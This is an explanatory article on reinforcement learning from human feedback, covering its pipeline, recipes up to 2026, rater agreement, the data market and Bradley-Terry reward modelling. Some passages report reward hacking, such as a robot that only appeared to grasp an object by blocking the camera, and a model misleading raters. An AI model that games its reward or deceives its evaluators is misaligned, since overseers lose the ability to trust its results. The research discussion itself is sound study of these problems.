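# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: How It Works, Why It Needs Scarce Expertise, and Where It Falls Short

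## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. For language models, the process has three basic steps. People read two or more answers to the same question and mark the best one. A second model learns to predict their choices. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the second model. RLHF became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and credited the method in its announcement. RLHF is one part of post-training, which is all the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

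In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries things and does more of whatever earns reward, so it needs a rule for assigning reward. In a video game, the score can be that rule. Nobody has such a rule for a clear explanation or a tactful email, but people can usually tell which of two explanations is better. The standard example is a backflip, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls "simple to judge but challenging to specify". OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded a simulated robot for flipping. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than one trained on a person's choices between short video clips.

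### A base model and an assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, mostly on web pages. In the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert, who trained open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), compares a base model with an assistant that Ai2 built from it. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. The assistant, Tülu 3 405B, names Bush as president, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

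The base model had the right name. It was continuing a document, and documents can drift off topic. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave another example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, might start discussing theories of gravity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT, the assistant OpenAI made from it, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

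### The pipeline in outline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the classic version of the pipeline, which produced InstructGPT. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write these answers. One prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 responded with more definitions, each followed by the same request, but the contractor wrote the sentence. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, and after it, a model answers questions instead of continuing the text.

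Training a model to imitate examples requires somebody to write every example, and it treats all departures from an example alike. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this training makes no distinction between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. The next stage therefore collects comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and human raters rank them from best to worst. InstructGPT's comparisons came from about 33,000 prompts.

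Developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model altered to output a single number. They train it to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. The reward model stands in for human judges because reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply. In the backflip experiment, a person spent under an hour judging clips while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice.

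In the last stage the assistant, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, without human labels). The reward model scores each answer as a whole, and an algorithm, in early work usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty lowers the score as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. According to Stiennon and colleagues, this penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single way of answering and keeps its answers close to the kind that the reward model saw in training. Developers can then collect comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

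### Origins

Researchers were training software agents on human ratings by 2008. The modern form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. A person saw two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. Comparisons worked better than scores because people found them much easier to give consistently. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from about 900 of these choices. The researchers made those choices themselves, so the result is little evidence of how well hired raters could have taught the same task. Contractors supplied most of the feedback in the paper's other experiments.

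Stiennon and colleagues moved the method to text, training models on about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explains some of their advantage, but correcting for length lowered the rate at which raters preferred them to human-written ones by only about five percentage points.

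InstructGPT produced the result that established RLHF's reputation. Raters preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

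The small model did what customers of OpenAI's programming interface asked for, which GPT-3 often failed to do, but it had not surpassed the larger model in knowledge. Raters who had contributed no training data preferred the small model at about the same rate as those who had, so it had not simply overfit to the preferences of the raters who trained it. Still, Ouyang and colleagues stated that they had matched the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and themselves. RLHF also made the model more useful to people with bad intentions. When asked how to shoplift without getting caught, InstructGPT gave tips, while GPT-3 rambled into a list of other questions.

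### Recipes from 2022 to 2026

The three-step recipe lasted a couple of years, with additions. Meta trained Llama 2 (July 2023) in several rounds, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It trained Llama 3 (July 2024) in six rounds, but used the reward model only to select good answers for further imitation, and replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a reward model. Lambert and his former Ai2 colleague Finbarr Timbers trace this history in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a summer 2026 conversation.

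The bigger change was verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests. Lambert and colleagues coined the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tulu 3* (2024). They kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a checking function. In Tülu 3 this was a small final stage on roughly 10,000 prompts, after training on about a million examples to imitate and a similar number of comparisons. Two months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek made it the main part of training for R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek used reward models for general preferences only in R1's final stage, alongside the automatic checks.

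The scale of reinforcement learning has grown a great deal. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described RLHF as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since the training used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining. Reinforcement learning for R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining its base model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Reflection trained Beam, its open-weight model, with reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs and found no sign of a plateau. Lambert now thinks the "unlocking" description fits only the lighter training recipes.

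Training methods changed again in 2026. Training one model on maths, code and tool use in a single run eventually improves some skills while weakening others, so many developers now train a specialist for each domain and then merge the specialists into one general model. Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2 (January 2026) introduced the usual technique for this, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The general model writes its own answer to a prompt, the relevant specialist calculates how likely it would have been to write each successive piece of that answer, and training moves the general model's probabilities towards the specialist's. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a merger of seven specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each combine ten or more. With the method in *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), one model kept 97.0% of the average gain of six specialists, compared with 79.8% for the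 strongest earlier method. Some developers use a different technique. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft trained the general model to imitate written-out solutions from three specialists.

Human preference is now one speciality among many. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists twelve specialists, including one for human preference and others for safety, following instructions and abstaining when appropriate. Beam merges just two experts, one for agentic work and one for alignment.

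Developers of the leading models do not release full details of their training, so it is not publicly known how much of this still relies on new human comparisons. Lambert guesses that some human preference data remains "in the loop" but that synthetic data has a much bigger role. Open recipes support his guess and also show how much the meaning of "RLHF" has changed. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses the term for reinforcement learning against a reward model that someone else had already released, with no new human labels, so any human judgement in that stage comes through that model. Yet *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) still calls RLHF the dominant technique for aligning models with human goals and values. That may be true for the narrow job of shaping behaviour, but RLHF clearly makes up a smaller share of the training effort than it once did. Timbers suspects that fashion is part of the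 reason, because Nvidia kept a traditional RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super and reported large gains from it.

Price was also a factor. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the price of a comparison at about $1.30 when a human judges it and one to two cents when a model does, which is called AI feedback. At every budget up to $1,000, the AI-labelled data did at least as well as the human data. At $13,000, the human data did better on helpfulness for two of the three models tested, but it never caught up on summarisation. The models were small and another AI model judged their outputs, so the study is a better guide for a university group than for a company that can spend millions on skilled raters.

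### Four assumptions

Trusting an assistant because it went through RLHF means assuming that raters can judge the work, that they judge it well, that the score captures their judgement, and that the trained behaviour carries over to new situations. Each assumption can fail in known ways, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) catalogues many of them.

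Raters hurry, particularly when they are paid per item, and some of their answers may not express a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Even a conscientious rater can be unable to judge an output correctly. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth. There is no similarly easy way to help people judge text. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

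The learned score can be wrong even when every comparison is right. In an experiment with the game Pong, Christiano and colleagues generated comparisons from the game's true score, which ruled out rater error, but collected them only at the start of training. The player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley forever.

InstructGPT's training carried over unevenly to new situations. Its data was almost exclusively in English, yet when asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote one in French. When asked for the same story in Swedish, it wrote mostly in English. A refusal to help with something dangerous could carry over just as unevenly, with more harmful results.

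Newer methods still have many of these problems. Verifiable rewards replace human raters with automatic checks where these exist, but a check may still miss what people wanted, and the behaviour learned in training still has to carry over to new situations. AI feedback replaces the human rater with a model, which raises the same questions about the model as about the rater.

Casper and colleagues sort their 23 problems by where they arise (the feedback, the reward model, the policy, or the joint training of the last two) and by whether they are tractable or fundamental. Better practice within RLHF could address a tractable problem, while overcoming a fundamental one would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They class thirteen as tractable, including careless raters, unstable optimisation and the difficulty of testing a reward model. The ten fundamental problems include tasks too hard for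 people to evaluate, raters whom a model can mislead, and reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The reward model has the highest proportion of fundamental problems, with four of its five in that group.

These labels are the researchers' judgements, and they say the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. They count rater carelessness as tractable although no one can eliminate it, and skilled work can ease a fundamental problem without removing it. Still, the division gives a rough idea of how expertise can help. A strong team can choose and instruct its raters better, keep training stable, and collect new comparisons before the policy starts producing outputs too unlike those the reward model was trained on. For the fundamental problems, Casper and colleagues recommend other safeguards alongside RLHF,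 ideally ones that fail in different ways. They warn that such safeguards may be hard to find because many of the same problems affect machine learning as a whole.

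## Human comparisons and what it takes to collect them

A comparison records a prompt, the answer a rater preferred, and another answer the rater liked less. It does not record how good either answer is. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, that both answers can be right or both wrong, and that a model can still learn from a careful choice between them.

Raters often see more than two answers at once, since they have to read the prompt anyway. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or six for four answers and 36 for nine, so InstructGPT had roughly ten times as many comparisons as prompts. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), raters picked only the best of four answers, which leaves the order of the other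 three unknown.

A rating is a score for a single answer, such as four out of five, and one person may give a four where another would give a three. InstructGPT's raters scored every answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts, but the reward model learned from their rankings. A demonstration is an answer that the rater writes, for use in supervised fine-tuning. A thumbs-up is one bit of information about one answer, from a user who saw no alternative. Some products do collect comparisons from their users. ChatGPT has shown people two answers side by side, and the image generator Midjourney records which of several pictures a user picks.

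Many developers also ask raters how strongly they prefer the response they chose. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Discarding them may not have helped, since Stiennon and colleagues, who used a nine-point scale, found that including hesitant choices improved their reward model, though less than confident ones did.

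### When clarity and correctness conflict

Suppose a rater is comparing two answers to a user who asked how leap years work. The first answer is that every fourth year gets an extra day, because the Earth takes about 365 and a quarter days to go round the Sun. The second gives the full rule, under which 1900 was an ordinary year and 2000 a leap year, but most people would have to read it twice. The first is much clearer but slightly wrong, so without guidance the rater could reasonably pick either.

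Under OpenAI's written instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues reprint, clear language counts as part of being helpful, and for most tasks raters should put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. But they should choose the more helpful answer if it is much more helpful, if it is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and if the task is not in a "high stakes domain" such as medical or legal advice. The leap-year question meets all three conditions, so raters should choose the clear answer.

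Suppose the user asks how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets an adult can take. The clear answer is two tablets every four hours. The muddled answer adds that the limit is eight tablets in 24 hours. Someone who followed the clear answer round the clock would take twelve. The muddled answer ranks higher because this is medical advice, so the exception does not apply.

For the training data, OpenAI instead told raters to put helpfulness first, because it had not yet worked out when the model should refuse a request. A rater following that rule might well have chosen the clear answer about the tablets. The instructions therefore affect what the reward model learns, as does the choice of rater.

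No set of written instructions covers every case. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters a list of qualities in rough order of importance, with clarity above accuracy, but admitted that there were no firm rules for trading one against another. Making those trade-offs was "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback". The raters had to gain this tacit knowledge by doing the work and hearing where the researchers disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues kept rewriting their instructions as they came to understand what they wanted to measure. Outsiders rarely see such documents. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that OpenAI published the full InstructGPT instructions in 2022 and later deleted them, and that he recovered a copy.

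### What OpenAI learned between 2019 and 2020

In the 2019 project, raters and researchers had different ideas of a good summary, and the researchers noticed too late. They had hired raters through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and sent it written instructions with about 100 example comparisons. After 60,000 human judgements, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

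Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and raters were told to penalise inaccuracy in instructions that didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that raters favoured copied sentences because checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is true. Continuous collection made this harder to catch in time, because new judgements went straight into training. By the time anyone identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's work.

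For the 2020 project, OpenAI switched to large batches, which left time to check the work, and its researchers got to know the raters. The researchers first did many comparisons themselves and argued about the results. New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. During the main work, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed if they had read the post first. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom. OpenAI also ran a chat room, held office hours, and occasionally discussed disputed cases on video calls. It kept the good raters and dismissed the worst.

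The researchers also checked whether the raters' standards shifted as they gained experience. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one fixed model, and the rate at which raters preferred the model's summaries stayed roughly constant.

By the end, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The summaries were also much better, but close contact doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the 2020 models were larger and started from a model already fine-tuned on human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had found that this starting point alone cut whole-sentence copying to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news. Some of the rise in agreement came from having raters choose between two summaries instead of four, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

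### How far raters agree

InstructGPT's team kept the hands-on approach and added a screening test. Anthropic was largely hands-off and let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It recruited them mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and checked their writing rather than their choices between responses, assuming that people who held interesting conversations with the model would also judge it well.

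| Who was compared | Choice | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: researchers with each other | Best of four | About 60% | 25% |
| Ziegler and colleagues: researchers with raters | Best of four | 38% (positive tone), 46% (summaries) | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers with each other | Better of two | 73% | 50% |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers with raters | Better of two | 77% | 50% |
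| Ouyang and colleagues: training raters with each other | Ranking, ties allowed | 72.6% | Roughly 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues: new raters with each other | Ranking, ties allowed | 77.3% | Roughly 50% |
| Bai and colleagues: researchers with crowdworkers | Better of two | About 63% | 50% |

The agreement rates need to be compared with the chance column, because two people who pick at random between two answers agree half the time. So 63% agreement is only about a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement, and 73% is a little under halfway.

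Agreement between raters is a poor measure of quality, though. In the InstructGPT study, new raters who had not taken the screening test agreed with each other slightly more than the screened raters did. Raters who all use the same shortcut will also agree very well. Anthropic trained its assistant on comparisons with low agreement, yet crowdworkers preferred its answers to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against reading much into that result. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers, but this did not improve their reward model.

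Some disagreement between raters comes from the question they are asked. A rater who has to choose the better of two answers overall may be weighing a useful answer against a safe one, and the next rater may weigh them differently. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Agreement was higher still among OpenAI's researchers, at about 95%, on summaries they had discussed. Discussing every comparison is impractical, but the figure suggests that much of the disagreement was about how to read the task.

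### Whether a recorded choice is a preference

All of this assumes that raters have preferences to report, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many do not. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave barely related answers. Many apparently had no opinion and made one up to be cooperative. Other people have relevant views but form a judgement on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, so their judgement changes with the wording.

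They looked for both patterns in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which the same person scored very similar items on a scale of 0 to 100. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater saw the same exchange, in which a user said hello and the assistant offered to help, three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

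The researchers then sorted 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given the same exchange inconsistent scores. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real opinion, 14 to a judgement made up on the spot, four to misreading or confusion about the task, and one to a real but unsettled view. Because the sample included only inconsistent ratings, these proportions do not apply to ratings as a whole.

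In PluriHarms, the inconsistent raters were also more lenient. The more consistent half scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, which explains why removing the most inconsistent raters reversed nearly one majority verdict in five. Random noise would cancel out in a large enough sample, but this inconsistency did not. The scale may explain part of the link, because someone who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A changed verdict is not necessarily a better one, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

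Another difficulty is that both datasets contain scores rather than comparisons. Someone who scores the same greeting 10 one day and 100 another might still choose reliably between a polite greeting and a rude one. The researchers accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than scoring them, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their argument is strongest for contested questions of harm, politics and values, where the side-by-side format helps less.

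The inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention was not the cause. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers cannot screen for it at hiring. They can, with little effort, repeat a few questions and check whether raters give the same answers. This can reveal a rater with no settled view, but not one who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

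An unstable preference can still be useful. If a rater picks the same answer three times out of four, a reward model can reasonably learn that as a weak preference. Problems arise when the model learns from variation that has nothing to do with the answers, such as the order in which they appeared.

### Who should rate

Whether a rater's own opinion matters depends on the rater's role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three accounts of that role, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

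On the extension account, raters stand in for developers who have no time to judge every case. The best rater most reliably chooses what the developers would have chosen, and the developers can overrule anyone who chooses differently. OpenAI's early projects worked largely this way. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates partly on how often they agreed with the researchers, with a flexible cut-off at 75%. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. This mix of nationalities is not a problem if the raters' job was to apply OpenAI's standards.

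On the evidence account, raters know something the developers do not. To learn a fact, such as a safe dose of a drug, developers need raters with the relevant expertise. To learn what a community finds offensive, they need a representative sample of its members, or people who are unusually good at judging what offends them. Members of a representative sample will disagree, and averaging their ratings discards the information the developers wanted. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work under this account because it relied on the crowdworkers' own understanding of helpfulness and harm.

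On the authority account, raters help decide how the system behaves because of whom they represent, like members of a small legislature. They must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developers must agree to abide by the result. Dismissing raters for unusual answers would defeat the purpose. The InstructGPT group would be a poor choice for this role. Coyne thinks the public should decide, for example, whether an assistant says who won the 2020 US presidential election or declines to answer, even though the question has a factual answer. That view is debatable, since a representative panel could vote to have the assistant withhold a plain fact.

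Developers often mix these accounts without noticing. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Raters could think they were being asked for OpenAI's view, their own or the general public's, and Coyne suggests that this uncertainty may be one reason they agree so little. He recommends collecting judgements of each quality separately, from whoever is best placed to make them. The higher agreement in *Safe RLHF* fits that advice, although the same crowdworkers judged both qualities.

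### Buying comparisons

Most developers buy comparisons from a supplier, and Lambert, who has done so, describes the process as expensive and easy to get wrong. Suppliers have more demand than they can meet, so they favour customers with large budgets or famous names, and newcomers may have to wait. Customers have to book work on maths and code weeks ahead. Some suppliers have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal action. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer from releasing the data.

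Timing matters because the most useful comparisons are on-policy data, meaning they compare answers from the model in training or a recent version of it. Models differ in the kinds of answers they produce, and a reward model may misjudge kinds that were missing from its training data. Ziegler and colleagues trained one summarization model with comparisons collected throughout training and another with only comparisons of the original model's answers. Raters preferred the first model's summaries about two times in three. Collecting new comparisons during training made no difference on a simpler task, continuing a story in a positive tone.

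Refreshing the data means collecting it in rounds. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers new models roughly every week for about five weeks. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with smaller contracts costing about $500,000. In the first weeks, the buyer reads the comparisons, finds that raters have misunderstood something, and changes the instructions. Much of this early data is thrown away. The buyer hopes to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week.

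To work to this schedule, a team needs working training code and reliable tests before the first delivery, or it will not know what to ask the supplier to change. An inexperienced team may still be paying in the last weeks for comparisons of answers from a model it does not trust, and those comparisons become less useful as the model changes. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that was never used in a final model, and that few organisations can make full use of human comparisons. This is one practitioner's judgement, but it explains why many newcomers use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model.

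Small decisions about the task can also cause trouble much later. To collect data on harm, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the more harmful of two answers, and the conversation continued from the answer they chose. This worked well for finding bad behaviour, but it produced many conversations that got steadily worse and few that showed how to recover. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have raters choose the better answer.

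How the developer pays raters also matters. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very high-quality conversations on Upwork, a freelancing site where they could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where they paid by the task. Mechanical Turk was much faster and supplied about 80% of their data. OpenAI's 2020 project paid raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed.

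### From crowdworkers to specialists

The business has since moved towards professional expertise. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that leading developers now hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals through specialised suppliers, usually for at least three months, part-time or full-time. Programming expertise is in the greatest demand.

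The suppliers have changed too. Scale AI took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta absorbed most of the company, several developers largely stopped using it because they did not want Meta to see what data they were buying. Surge, Mercor and Handshake took over much of the work. Kourabi and Patel estimate Surge's revenue at close to $1 billion a year. OpenAI is building its own data team to rely less on these firms, and xAI has hired "AI tutors" directly from the start.

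Many of these specialists design tasks, write reference solutions and draw up marking schemes, and spend little time comparing answers. Developers use this material to reward the model, either automatically or with another model as the marker. Some expert evaluations still use comparisons. For GDPval, an OpenAI test covering 44 occupations, experts with an average of 14 years' experience helped create the tasks, and graders with professional expertise choose between a model's work and a human professional's.

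In their early projects, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trained one model on specialists' comparisons and another on crowdworkers', so those projects don't measure how much specialists add. They do suggest that specialists help most when an answer contains facts that other people cannot check. In the paracetamol example, the rater has to know the daily limit, and coaching in the developer's preferences won't teach it. This advantage shrinks once a model's work becomes too hard for even specialists to check.

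Expertise helps much less with ambiguity. OpenAI's researchers knew best what they wanted from a summary, yet they disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time. Training raters in the developer's standards is likely to improve judgments of tone more than hiring people with better qualifications. A cross-section of the public may be better suited than a panel of professionals to judging what is offensive.

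Expertise also doesn't guarantee that raters will check the answers they compare. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. They didn't need medical or legal training to discover this, but they did need the time and a reason to click the links.

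## The reward model: turning comparisons into a score

A language model normally ends in a layer that gives every word, or piece of a word, a probability of coming next. To turn the fine-tuned model into a reward model, developers replace this layer with a much smaller one that outputs a single number. After processing the prompt and a finished answer, the model holds a long list of internal values that depend on the whole text. The new layer multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the answer's score.

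Training adjusts these weights, and usually the rest of the model too, until the scores fit the raters' choices. Developers can skip the reward model by using methods such as DPO. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives practical reasons to keep it: developers can train it by ordinary supervised learning, test it on its own, and use it to score answers that no person has rated.

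### From choices to scores

Raters choose between responses, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength. The probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so a competitor with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times out of four.

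A neural network can output negative numbers, so developers treat its score as the logarithm of a strength. An answer with score a has strength exp(a), meaning e (about 2.718) raised to the power a. If the scores of A and B are a and b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(a) gives the second, which is the logistic function of the score difference. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1 and A has a 73% chance of winning.

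The training loss follows from this. Good scores are ones that make the raters' actual choices probable. The probability of a whole set of independent choices is the product of their separate probabilities, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer).

If the rater chose A in the example, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Each training step pushes the two scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the response the rater rejected, so B, the less expected choice, pushes them 2.7 times as hard as A would.

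| Score gap | Chance that the higher-scoring answer wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The RLHF Book describes two refinements. The first addresses overfitting, which occurs when comparisons from the same ranking, which share a prompt, are scattered through the training data. OpenAI put all the comparisons from one prompt into the same training step and averaged their losses. The second uses the strength of each preference. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap before calculating the loss, so a strongly preferred answer needed a bigger lead to achieve the same loss. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because its benefit shrank with scale.

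Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ask why a model developed for matches between players should suit language model answers. A chess player meets many opponents, but an answer may be compared with another answer only once. That is too little data to estimate a separate strength for each answer. A reward model has to score an answer by its resemblance to others, so its scores depend on how well the network generalises as well as on the Bradley-Terry formula.

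The formula also assumes that responses can be ranked on a single scale. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by the same majority, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

### What the score leaves out

The score has no fixed zero. Adding 10 to every score changes neither the differences between scores nor the predicted choices, so a score of −3 does not mean that an answer is bad.

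Scores for different prompts are not comparable. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to only one prompt would not change the loss. A poem that scores 4 is not necessarily better than a piece of tax advice that scores 2.

We also can't tell from the score why raters preferred an answer. Suppose raters keep choosing a short, clear explanation of leap years over a complete one. They may be choosing it for its clarity, but a reward model could fit their choices equally well by favouring short answers. Lambert's list of what a reward model compresses into one number includes helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

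### When raters want different things

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a short story. Answer A is gentle, and answer B mixes praise with criticism. If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, the loss is lowest when the reward model correctly predicts a 60% chance that the next rater will choose A. This requires A's score to exceed B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Problems arise when a policy is trained to maximize a score that was fitted to predict raters' choices. A scores higher, so with enough optimization the policy gives everyone A, including the 40% who wanted B. The score gap would also be 0.41 if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose A 60% of the time, but then giving everyone A would do little harm. Pooled comparisons show the same 60–40 split in both cases, so the reward model can't distinguish them.

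Adding a third answer, C, which gives harsh feedback, can reverse the order of the first two. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers gentle, mixed, harsh, while 40% rank them mixed, harsh, gentle, and each pair is compared equally often. The gentle answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The mixed answer wins 40% against the gentle one and 100% against the harsh one, so it has more wins in total. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for mixed, 1.24 for gentle and 0 for harsh. The mixed answer now scores highest, although most raters still prefer the gentle one and nobody ranks the harsh one first. The mixed answer may well be the better compromise, but it scores highest because the fit ranks answers by total wins, a rule nobody decided on.

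Economists have studied how to combine people's preferences since at least 1950, when Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule for three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One is that a third option should not affect the ranking of the other two. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses such results to argue that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. It adds that written principles do not solve the problem if training still turns them into one number per answer.

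The objection is weaker when the prompt shows what the user wants. A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it can give harsh feedback a higher score when the user asks for it. The objection is stronger when people with conflicting preferences write the same prompt, or when they disagree about what an assistant should tell any user.

One approach is to train a separate reward model for each group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that this usually requires stable, coherent groups, but preferences shift and group membership can be ambiguous or private. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related method that places each person on a few hidden dimensions, much as political scientists place legislators on a left-right scale, and adapts the reward to that position. This method avoids fixed groups but still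 needs several choices from each person.

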